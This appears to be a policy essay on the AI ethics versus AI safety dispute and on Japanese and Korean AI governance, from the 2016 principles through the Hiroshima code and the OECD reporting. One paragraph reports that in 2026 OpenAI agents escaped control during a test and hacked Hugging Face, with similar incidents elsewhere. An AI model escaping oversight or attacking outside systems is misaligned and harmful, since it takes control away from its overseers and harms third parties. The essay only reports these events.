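# AI policy debate in Japan and South Korea, and why ethics and safety advocates have seldom clashed there

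## The English-language dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and what a weak rivalry means

Japan and South Korea each have a national law on artificial intelligence (AI) and a government AI safety institute. Concerns about AI in both countries fall into two broad groups, ethics and safety. AI ethics is work and advocacy centred on harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy and unfair treatment at work. AI safety is work and advocacy to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm through misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, or through people losing control of AI systems. In the United States and Britain, advocates on the two sides have argued in public for years over which concern matters more. In Japan and South Korea they seem to have done so rarely, though it is not obvious whether this is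 true or why.

*There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) illustrates the first concern with a system that refuses a woman the credit card limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. Piper wrote that other researchers were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend as those systems grow more powerful. The two fields overlap, since researchers in both want to know how a model reached its answer. Ethics researchers want this so that a rejected applicant can appeal, and alignment researchers want it so that engineers can spot a dangerous plan.

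### The exchange of 2023

The quarrel reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They questioned whether humanity should build minds that might eventually outnumber and replace it, and raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. They also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on synthetic media, and public money for technical safety research.

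Their first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The authors objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the signatories had treated questionable ideas as given and so set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

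All four then replied jointly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They attributed the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these.

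The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, did not fit neatly into either camp, because she thought present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's much shorter *Statement on AI Risk* declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported on 30 May that it had more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Of the first fifty people on the Center's list, five work in China and none is listed with a Japanese or South Korean affiliation, though this is a small sample and the Center chose the order.

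The replies made the same argument as those in March. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reported that many AI researchers and ethicists were frustrated by the doomsday talk, and added two objections of its own. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies, and that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence would draw regulators away from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already answered much of this in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he asked governments to confront extinction risk while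 they grappled with immediate risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas wrote in 2024 that the March exchange had brought the tension between the two communities to broader attention.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the attention and money available for AI's dangers are fixed. If they are, a hearing on extinction takes attention away from people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. If alarm about one danger instead makes legislators readier to act on the other, the two groups help each other, even if they dislike each other's rhetoric. The book chapter *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) takes the second view. It argues that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstanding, and that both groups would do better to oppose the people who want AI development to go faster. This answers the worry about resources, but it is a weaker answer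 to critics who think the extinction scenarios are false, since they have no reason to support a claim they consider hype.

### The quarrel in 2025 and 2026

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the divide in research by examining co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same field, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between fields. However, the study sorted papers largely by keyword, and by that method 51% of those authors had published in both fields. Researchers in different fields can also publish separately without being in dispute, as cardiologists and dermatologists usually do.

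Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked the more useful question of how researchers treat the other field when they write. They distinguished four modes:

- radical confrontation, in which one side tries to discredit the other;
- disengagement, in which it does not take up the other's arguments;
- compartmentalized coexistence, in which the two share venues and talk past each other;
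- critical bridging, in which they map their disagreements and work on shared problems.

A language model sorted 3,555 papers and placed 95.4% under disengagement. It classified 72 as coexisting, 59 as bridging and only 32 as confrontational. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). The model's initial agreement with the two researchers was only moderate, so the small counts could shift, but disengagement would still be by far the largest category even if many papers were misclassified. Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the camps have never been completely separate.

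Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. Similar silence in Japanese or Korean journals would therefore not be evidence that the two fields get along unusually well there. English speakers carry on the dispute mainly in open letters, newspapers, newsletters and interviews, so a fair comparison has to cover the equivalent sources in Japanese and Korean.

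Outside the journals, 2026 brought both a coalition and renewed hostility. On 4 March the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of 33 principles on AI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists among the supporters the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the American Federation of Teachers and the consumer group Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation also endorsed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. The principles range from human control over AI to criminal liability for executives responsible for certain grave harms. Organisations with very different worries could therefore sign the same text, although nobody who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* is among the endorsers whom the release names.

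In late July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Other developers reported similar incidents. On 14 September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation, concluded from these events that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. The same day, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Both outlets are on the American left, so the split does not follow party lines.

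Three days later, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney went further in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), criticising "policymakers who should know better" for accepting what the three regard as the technology industry's story. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called the claims of existential risk overblown and spoke of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to constrain them. Three and a half years after the pause letter, and despite the summer's incidents, two of the same critics were still making much the same objection.

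### What would count as a weak rivalry

The lack of such a quarrel in Japan does not necessarily mean that the Japanese don't worry about AI, though there is some evidence that they worry less. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 white paper on Japan from a Washington think tank, describes a public more optimistic about AI than Western publics and less anxious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match people across most tasks. It adds that the public had shown little interest in AI ethics or governance before ChatGPT. The paper predates the incidents of the following summer, so its findings may no longer hold. Even if they do, they don't show how the minority who do worry treat each other.

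The ethics–safety rivalry is public competition between advocates of AI ethics and of AI safety for attention, money or legal priority. It is narrower than fear of AI or conflict over it. CSIS reports legal and policy discussion in Japan over copyright and generative AI, for example, but artists can fight AI companies bitterly over copyright without anyone mentioning extinction. A country could have widespread fear of AI and many lawsuits over it but no such rivalry, because the same people voice both ethics and safety concerns or because one of the two camps hardly exists.

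Three signs of a rivalry are open to observation.

1. **Separate organisations.** Each concern has its own institutes, funders or campaign groups. In the English-speaking case the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety stand on one side and DAIR on the other.
2. **Public criticism of one another.** People on one side attack the priorities or motives of the other in print or on air, as Mitchell did in 2023 and Gebru did in 2026. Criticism of AI companies alone does not count, and neither does a general remark that present harms matter.
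3. **Competing demands on the same law or budget.** One side asks for a provision or a sum of money that the other opposes, or wants spent on its own concern.

Separate organisations are the weakest of these signs of rivalry, since they may simply divide the labour. Competing demands would be the strongest, but the English-language record on them is mixed. In 2023 safety advocates wanted a pause and funding for technical safety research, while ethics advocates wanted regulators to look at labour and accountability, but both wanted watermarks. It would therefore be unfair to expect a clearer split in Japan or South Korea than in Britain and the United States.

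The signs also cover only what people do in public, so they can miss a dispute settled inside a government advisory committee, which may leave no trace except a compromise sentence in a report. They don't show why a rivalry is weak, either. One possible cause is the developmental state, meaning a state that makes industrial growth its leading aim and steers private firms towards it, but any explanation has to wait until the evidence shows that the rivalry is weak.

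### The words for safety, ethics and trust

Labels make poor evidence in this comparison, because the Japanese and Korean words do not divide the field where the English ones do.

Japanese policy writing has two words close to "safety". 安全 (*anzen*) is the absence of danger, which an engineer can test. 安心 (*anshin*) is peace of mind. Officials often combine them as 安全・安心 when they write about food, earthquakes or crime. The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and its English phrase was "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Japanese version replaces "secure", which suggests protection from attack, with 安心, which suggests reassurance. Ethics is 倫理 (*rinri*) and trust is 信頼 (*shinrai*). A related noun, 信頼性, can mean trustworthiness or technical reliability.

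The Korean words 안전 (*anjeon*, safety), 윤리 (*yulli*, ethics) and 신뢰 (*silloe*, trust) have the same Chinese roots as the Japanese *anzen*, *rinri* and *shinrai*. The South Korean government used 윤리 for its 2020 AI ethics standards, and 신뢰 is in the official title of the AI Basic Act, the country's law on AI development and trust.

In both countries, the official definition of AI safety includes everyday harms. In its 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety, Japan's AI Safety Institute described a condition in which fairness, privacy, security and transparency are all maintained. It used this broad definition even though its Japanese name, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, borrows the English word "safety", which might suggest the narrower foreign meaning. South Korean legislators, in the AI Basic Act's provision on a safety institute, defined AI safety as a state that protects people's lives, bodies and property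 from AI's risks and preserves the basis of trust in an AI society. Under either definition, a discriminatory hiring tool or a fraudulent deepfake can be a safety problem. A Korean official who speaks of AI 안전 (AI safety) has therefore not taken a side in the English-language dispute, and the harms people write about indicate their position better than the term they use.

### Main measures, 2016 to January 2026

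CSIS gives most of the Japanese dates up to May 2025.

- **April 2016, Japan:** proposal for AI development principles at the G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu
- **December 2016, South Korea:** master plan for the intelligent information society
- **March 2017, Japan:** first AI technology strategy
- **March 2019, Japan:** Social Principles of Human-Centric AI
- **December 2019, South Korea:** National Strategy for AI
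- **December 2020, South Korea:** national AI ethics standards
- **May 2021, South Korea:** strategy for trustworthy AI
- **January 2022, Japan:** governance guidelines for putting the AI principles into practice, version 1.1
- **May 2023, Japan:** AI Strategy Council; start of the Hiroshima Process
- **October 2023, G7:** Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct
- **February 2024, Japan:** AI safety institute (J-AISI)
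- **April 2024, Japan:** AI Guidelines for Business
- **May 2024, South Korea:** AI Seoul Summit, with Britain as co-host
- **November 2024, South Korea:** AI safety institute (K-AISI)
- **December 2024, South Korea:** passage of the AI Basic Act
- **May 2025, Japan:** passage of the AI Promotion Act
- **December 2025, Japan:** first AI Basic Plan under that act
- **22 January 2026, South Korea:** entry into force of the AI Basic Act

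## How Japan's committees wrote human-centric AI principles

Between 2016 and 2019, three Japanese government panels each wrote a list of AI principles. The panels shared members, and each worked from earlier texts. From the start, they listed human control and physical safety alongside privacy and dignity, seven years before the pause letter set off arguments among English-speaking researchers over such priorities. The later lists were written for society at large rather than for developers, and they included less detail about control.

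### The proposal to the G7 in 2016

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, began this work in 2015. Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), describes a first study group of twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, with no lawyers. A larger and more mixed panel followed in February 2016. Kozuka counts 47 members, while MIC's background slides, *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項*, list 37. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel. Its members included law professors, economists, the deep-learning researcher Yutaka Matsuo, and Arisa Ema, who studies the relation between technology and society.

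MIC asked the panel to look ahead to the 2040s, and it sorted the risks of networked AI into two groups. One covered failures of function, from hacking and opaque algorithms to loss of control, where people find it hard or impossible to rein in a runaway system. The other covered harm to rights and the legal order, including accidents, crime (such as terrorists' use of autonomous weapons), breaches of privacy, hidden manipulation of people's decisions and damage to democracy. In the English-language dispute, several of these risks are divided between the ethics and safety camps, but the panel seems to have treated them all as part of the same risk assessment.

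Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and later prime minister, took eight principles to the G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu at the end of April. MIC's one-page handout for the meeting, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists them as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans could control the system, safety meant that it would not endanger lives or bodies, and ethics meant that researchers would respect human dignity and autonomy. The other ministers agreed to an international discussion.

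*Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), in the Thai newspaper The Nation, attributed the proposal to fears that AI programs would run out of control or leak personal information. The newspaper expected rules that developers would have to obey, but MIC's handout proposed only a framework that they would take into account.

Japanese officials were also reading foreign work on long-term safety. MIC's slides listed the Future of Life Institute among the organisations to watch, and presented the eight principles alongside an American research plan of October 2016 that discussed AI systems able to improve themselves.

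### Nine draft principles for developers in 2017

In October 2016 the ministry convened a successor panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, with 34 members and four advisers. It published nine draft principles in July 2017. The new principle, collaboration, was that developers should make their systems work with other people's.

The older principles became more specific, as Kozuka shows in going through the drafters' comments:

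- **Controllability:** developers should test a system before use, and consider human supervision and ways to shut it down or cut it off from the network.
- **Safety:** the principle now protected property as well as life and body.
- **Transparency:** developers of self-learning systems should make it possible to check afterwards how a system came to do harm.
- **Ethics:** developers should prevent unfair discrimination that arises from prejudice in training data. In 2016 MIC's slides had still listed the treatment of prejudice as an open question.

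The drafters insisted that the text was not regulation. They called it soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty, and wrote that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat it as a step towards rules. They left out enforcement and avoided the question of who pays when a system causes damage. Kozuka suggests that developers may have gained a "safe harbour", since a firm that followed the guidelines could at least show it had acted in good faith.

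Disagreement among experts was another reason to keep the text vague. Someone who had helped draft the ministry's principles told James Wright, in an interview for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), that some computer scientists argued humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said they must. The drafters chose abstract wording and soft law so that everyone could agree.

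Lawyers and computer scientists on the Japanese committee disagreed about catastrophic risk, though the published principle on controllability barely reflects this. The lawyers wanted a duty of control, and the computer scientists doubted that anyone could fulfil it. This was not a rivalry between ethics and safety, because the lawyers weren't asking the committee to discuss discrimination instead. Soft law also made the compromise easier, because the drafters could add a principle without taking money or legal force from another.

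### The Social Principles of 2019

Responsibility then moved up to the Cabinet Office, partly because several ministries were competing for control of AI policy. One of Wright's interviewees said that MIC had coined the phrase "AI network society" to claim a role in AI, since it was responsible for networks while other ministries handled industry and technology. The Cabinet Office opened its own study group in April 2018. The group became a formal council in February 2019, and the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI the next month.

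The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* lists 25 council members. Sudoh again chaired the council, and he, Ema, Matsuo and two others had served on the 2016 panel. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, the main business federation. At least eleven members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who has since written about the risks of advanced AI to humanity, served alongside Ema. The list includes no trade union or civil liberties group, so concern about AI's harms reached the council mainly through academics.

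They began with Society 5.0, the government's name since 2016 for the society it hopes will follow the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. Sensors would collect data from the physical world, and AI would analyse it to support economic growth and help address social problems such as ageing. To reach Society 5.0, the council said, Japan must become an "AI-ready society" by adapting people's skills, social systems, industrial structures, support for innovation, and governance to the use of AI.

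Three philosophies state the values that such a society should serve:

- **Dignity:** people should use AI as a tool to develop their abilities, and should not become over-dependent on it or let it control their behaviour.
- **Diversity and inclusion:** people of different backgrounds should be able to pursue their own well-being.
- **Sustainability:** AI should help to create businesses, reduce social disparities and deal with problems such as climate change.

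Seven principles follow.

1. **Human-centric.** AI must not infringe constitutional or internationally recognised rights. People must decide for themselves how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the results.
2. **Education and literacy.** Everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, including how bias enters data.
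3. **Privacy protection.** Individuals should have a real part in managing their personal data, and more sensitive data need more protection.
4. **Ensuring security.** Society should weigh benefits against risks, support research that reduces the risks, and avoid depending on one AI system or a few.
5. **Fair competition.** Dominant countries and companies should not use their position to collect data unfairly, and AI should not concentrate wealth and influence.
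6. **Fairness, accountability and transparency.** AI should not discriminate without justification by race, gender, nationality, age, politics or religion, and people should receive explanations suited to the case.
7. **Innovation.** Universities, firms and governments should cooperate across borders, and the government should reform regulations that hold AI back.

Wright describes this text as essentially a consolidation of the ministry's earlier guidelines. That is broadly right, but the headings changed.

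| Concern | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Controllability | Controllability | No separate heading |
| Physical safety | Safety | Safety | No separate heading; touched on under security |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy protection |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned | Within ethics | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Market power | Not mentioned | Not a heading | Fair competition |
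| Promotion of AI | Not mentioned | Not a heading | Innovation |

The headings are most likely missing because the audience changed. The 2017 drafters wrote for engineers, who can build an off switch, while the 2019 council wrote for society, especially legislators and officials. The council left developers and operators to draw up their own principles for research and development. I would not read the missing headings as a victory of ethics over safety, since the council also added headings on competition and innovation, which neither camp had made its main cause.

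### AI as a means, and the limits left open

The council thought of AI as a means to an end. It wrote that machines may take over complex processes, but that humans still have to answer the question "What are we using AI for?" Under this principle, people are responsible for decisions made with AI and cannot blame the system. The principle also gives ethics researchers a basis for objecting when AI makes a service more efficient but degrades the people who depend on it.

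The idea of AI as a tool is less helpful for deciding when to forbid a use or hold back a system. The council ruled out violations of basic rights in general terms, but it didn't name any application that Japan should forbid, any level of danger at which a developer should hold a system back, or any body to decide whether a particular use was unacceptable. Calling AI a tool also assumes that its user controls it, so it doesn't answer the computer scientists who doubted in 2017 that people would keep control of AI.

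According to a council member whom Wright interviewed, the council debated one concrete limit, a principle against developing or using AI for military purposes. It would have followed Article 9 of the constitution, by which Japan renounces war. Other members hesitated to put something so political in an official document. Wright reports that the council dropped the proposal so that the principles could win international agreement, including from the United States and China.

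The council used very strong language about danger in the text's introduction, which opens with challenges that "endanger the survival of humankind". These challenges were environmental damage, inequality and the depletion of resources, and the council presented AI as a key technology for dealing with them.

### From principles to the AI Guidelines for Business

Companies needed more practical guidance, and by 2022 they had three official sets: MIC's 2017 text for developers, its 2019 text on using AI, and guidelines on putting the principles into practice from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) explains that the two ministries merged these into the AI Guidelines for Business, held a month of public consultation and published the result in April 2024. They have since revised it twice, and the current version, 1.2, dates from 31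 March 2026.

MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) divides the guidance into basic philosophies (why), guiding principles on what firms should do (what) and an appendix of suggested methods (how). Separate parts address firms that develop AI, firms that provide it as a service and firms that use it in their business. The 2024 edition again gave safety its own heading, among ten principles common to all three kinds of firm.

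Under its fairness principle, the council asked in 2019 that AI treat everyone without unjustified discrimination, which gives a personnel manager very little guidance. The 2024 guidelines turned this into tasks. Developers should manage the quality of training data, because bias can enter there. A firm that uses AI should ensure that the data it enters is fair, watch for bias in its prompts, and take responsibility for deciding whether to act on the output. To follow the guidelines, a company that ranks job applicants with AI would have to examine the records it feeds in, check how it words its requests, and make someone responsible for each rejection. The firm still has to judge what counts as fair enough, and the guidelines set no penalty if it judges badly.

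Officials revised the text for 2026 because AI agents and AI in robots and other machines had brought new risks. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) records requests from advisers for clearer examples of risks and how to address them. Others worried that the growing document would be too much for small firms and local governments. The old structure of expert panels remains in place. MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026) still lists Sudoh as chair of the Conference toward AI Network Society, which approves the updates.

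The guidelines still matter now that Japan has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act. Only one of the Act's 28 articles effectively addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), so firms look to the guidelines for much of what the government expects of them.

### Wright's charge of ethics-washing

Wright, an anthropologist, doubts that any of this has changed much. He read official documents from 2014 to 2023 and in 2021 interviewed three committee members in English, for about an hour each. In his subtitle he asks whether Japan was "ethics-washing", meaning adopting ethical principles to delay regulation or look responsible, and he concludes that it was, "on a national scale".

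His account starts with a journal cover published by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' professional association. It showed a humanoid maid, a young woman with a broom in one hand and a book in the other, and many people called it sexist. Ema persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee in 2014, but the guidelines it issued in 2017 did not mention sexism or gender. One article asked AI itself to obey the guidelines if it was to become a member of society. A committee member said the guidelines would reassure the public that researchers "are not mad scientists".

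Wright finds the same pattern in government. He argues that officials treat ethics as something to add after engineers have developed a technology, so that the public will accept it. In his view, they also value principles as a way to gain international standing, and they place both the dangers and the benefits of AI in an imagined future, which lets them avoid dealing with present discrimination. He quotes Ema's calculation that only 13.8% of those who wrote the Social Principles were women, although the text describes a hoped-for society that transcends gender.

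In a footnote, Wright connects this to the complaint about distraction that Gebru and others make in English. But he directs the complaint at the Japanese government and AI researchers, and his study doesn't describe any ethics researcher attacking the priorities of a Japanese campaign on catastrophic risk.

The three interviews are good evidence that particular arguments took place, such as those over human control and military AI, because the interviewees had no obvious reason to invent them. The interviews can't show how many members held each view, or what the officials who ran the meetings wanted. The interviewees also disagreed about the idea of an "AI network society". One traced it to a Japanese way of thinking about humans and machines, while another attributed it only to rivalry between ministries. All three believed that Japan's drafts had influenced the principles that the OECD,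 a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in May 2019. They may be right, but they sat on the committees and so have an interest in believing this.

The council's minutes offer a wider view. Wright used them to see how members compared their wording with the European Union's. Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision of Social Principles* applies quantitative text analysis to eight sessions from 2018. The minutes may be incomplete, however, because the chair could withhold sensitive discussions.

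Wright's claim that the principles lacked enforcement is well supported, since the drafters said so themselves. His claim about the principles' purpose is harder to establish, because a government that wanted to avoid regulation would publish much the same document as one that honestly thought regulation premature.

### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law hold that regulation was premature. METI argued in its 2019 and 2021 reports that detailed rules go out of date when technology moves quickly, so the state should set goals such as privacy and fair competition and let firms decide how to meet them. Under this approach, which METI called agile governance, a firm analyses its risks, sets goals, designs and runs its controls, checks the results and repeats the cycle. The government revises its own guidance in the same way.

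Hiroki Habuka, who worked on these reports at METI before moving to Kyoto University, defended this approach to foreign readers in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*. He pointed out that Japan already has binding laws in some sectors. For example, high-speed traders who use algorithms must register, and large online platforms must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings. On this view, the principles fill the gaps between existing laws, and critics who look only at them will underestimate how much law applies to AI.

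This fairly answers part of Wright's charge. Three editions of the guidelines in two years also suggest that the government does revise them, as it promised. But MIC and METI justify their approach partly by its effect on uptake. In an earlier edition, they warned that serious risks could obstruct the use of AI by causing social friction, and that excessive precautions could obstruct it too. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system may want a remedy whether or not it helps uptake. Soft law doesn't provide one, so they have none unless another law covers the case.

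Agile governance also depends on learning from mistakes. This works reasonably well for a biased hiring tool, which a firm can correct if people notice the bias and the firm listens to their complaints. It works much less well for catastrophic risk, because the first serious mistake may do more harm than any later revision could repair.

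## How the Hiroshima Process put everyday and catastrophic risks in one code

In 2023 the Japanese government, which preferred soft law at home, promoted it abroad too. In May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima Process at the summit he hosted for the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States and Britain. By the end of the year, the G7 had agreed a code of conduct that puts nuclear weapons and discrimination in one list of risks. The American and British governments accepted this list while advocates in both countries were still arguing over which risk deserved more attention.

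### A code for countries with different laws

G7 participants were regulating AI in different ways. The European Union was preparing a binding AI Act, while Japan relied on guidelines. According to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a company can break EU law by skipping a required step, such as technical documentation for a high-risk system, whereas Japanese authorities decide whether to act based on whether harm has occurred.

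The Japanese government therefore aimed for interoperability, in which countries keep their own rules but make them compatible. CSIS describes this as accepting that countries differ in values as well as legal systems. The G7 wrote the idea into the code, which lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way.

The G7 took about seven months to agree on the package. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, traces the process from the May summit through a ministerial meeting in September and a UN forum on internet governance in Kyoto in October. That month the leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and the code, and promised in a joint statement to review both as the technology changed (G7, 2023). Ministers endorsed the complete package on 1 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it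 the first AI policy package that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

The code also had American roots. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the US developer Inflection AI praised it for building on commitments that companies had made at the White House in July and extending them to other countries.

### Eleven actions and a list of risks

The guiding principles state the aims, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns them into eleven actions. The first is to test systems throughout development, and especially before release. Developers should use both their own staff and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In designing these tests, they "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate":

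- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where AI makes them easier to develop or obtain
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models "making copies of themselves" or training other models
- "harmful bias and discrimination", and breaches of privacy law
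- threats to "democratic values and human rights", for example through disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community

The G7 did not rank these risks or set a test result at which a developer must hold a system back. It did declare some conduct unacceptable, including developing AI in ways that facilitate terrorism, undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights. This language is firmer than what Japan's council used in 2019, but developers still have to decide what counts as a substantial risk.

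Once a system is on the market, its developer should watch for faults and misuse, for instance by paying outsiders who report weaknesses. With each significant release, the developer should publish a report on the system's limits, its test results and its effects on fairness and privacy. Developers should also tell one another, governments and researchers about incidents, including attempts to get around safeguards.

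Under the code, developers should guard against theft of model weights by limiting access to them and watching for disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who had them could run a copy of the model. Developers should also mark AI-generated content with watermarks or similar techniques where technically feasible. They should reduce bias in the data they collect, prevent systems from revealing personal information, and respect copyright. The remaining actions concern internal governance, technical standards, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and health.

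The code does not treat everyday and catastrophic risks equally throughout. Weapons and self-replication appear by name only in the testing list. The G7's examples in the action on research are democratic values, human rights, children, privacy, intellectual property, bias and disinformation. A developer who followed the examples closely would test for catastrophic risks but spend much of its research money on present harms. The code also has no separate action on human control, which Japan's drafters had made a principle in 2016 and 2017. Yoshinaga suggests reviving that principle as AI systems become more autonomous.

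### The reporting framework of 2025

The G7 had promised to develop ways of monitoring the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), members asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism during Italy's presidency in 2024. After a trial that summer, the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

Participating organisations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The main independent study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It counts 39 questions in seven sections, on topics from risk assessment and security to content marking and social benefits. The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, includes questions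 about how a firm tests a system before release, how it reduces bias in training data and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Most answers are free text of any length.

The OECD states that it does not review, screen or verify reports before publication, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. No binding law backs the framework, as Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) pointed out when the framework opened.

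By 30 November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, so about 44 have taken part, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Japanese organisations submitted nine of the first 24 reports, more than those of any other country, as the University of Tokyo (2026) also noted. In 2026 French organisations submitted more reports than Japanese ones, ten to eight, perhaps because France held the G7 presidency that year and Paris hosted the launch of a revised questionnaire.

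South Korea, which is not a G7 member, has only two participants in the framework, Fayston Preparatory School and By My Side Labs. None of the country's large AI developers has reported, so readers can learn almost nothing from the framework about how Korean companies weigh the two kinds of risk.

Early analyses found that the reports were hard to compare. The first 24 ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Bogen and colleagues found few figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard works, and most firms did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, blamed some of the variation on the form's loose design.

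### Two answers to the same question

The first question on the 2025 form was how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". NTT (2025), the Japanese telecommunications group, answered that it applies a common checklist to each use of AI and assigns the use to one of three levels: prohibited, high or limited.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company classifies risks by what a model can do. OpenAI scores each model's capability in several risk categories from its *Preparedness Framework*, including help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. A model that scores "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

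Suppose a customer wants to use a language model to rank job applicants. With NTT's method, staff would assess the use and might rate recruitment as high risk because a biased ranking could keep people from getting jobs. They could still miss a dangerous ability that no customer has asked for. With OpenAI's method, staff would assess the model. If it could help someone make a pathogen, it would need safeguards even though this customer only wants to sort CVs. However, a score for dangerous capabilities would not reveal that the tool ranks women too low.

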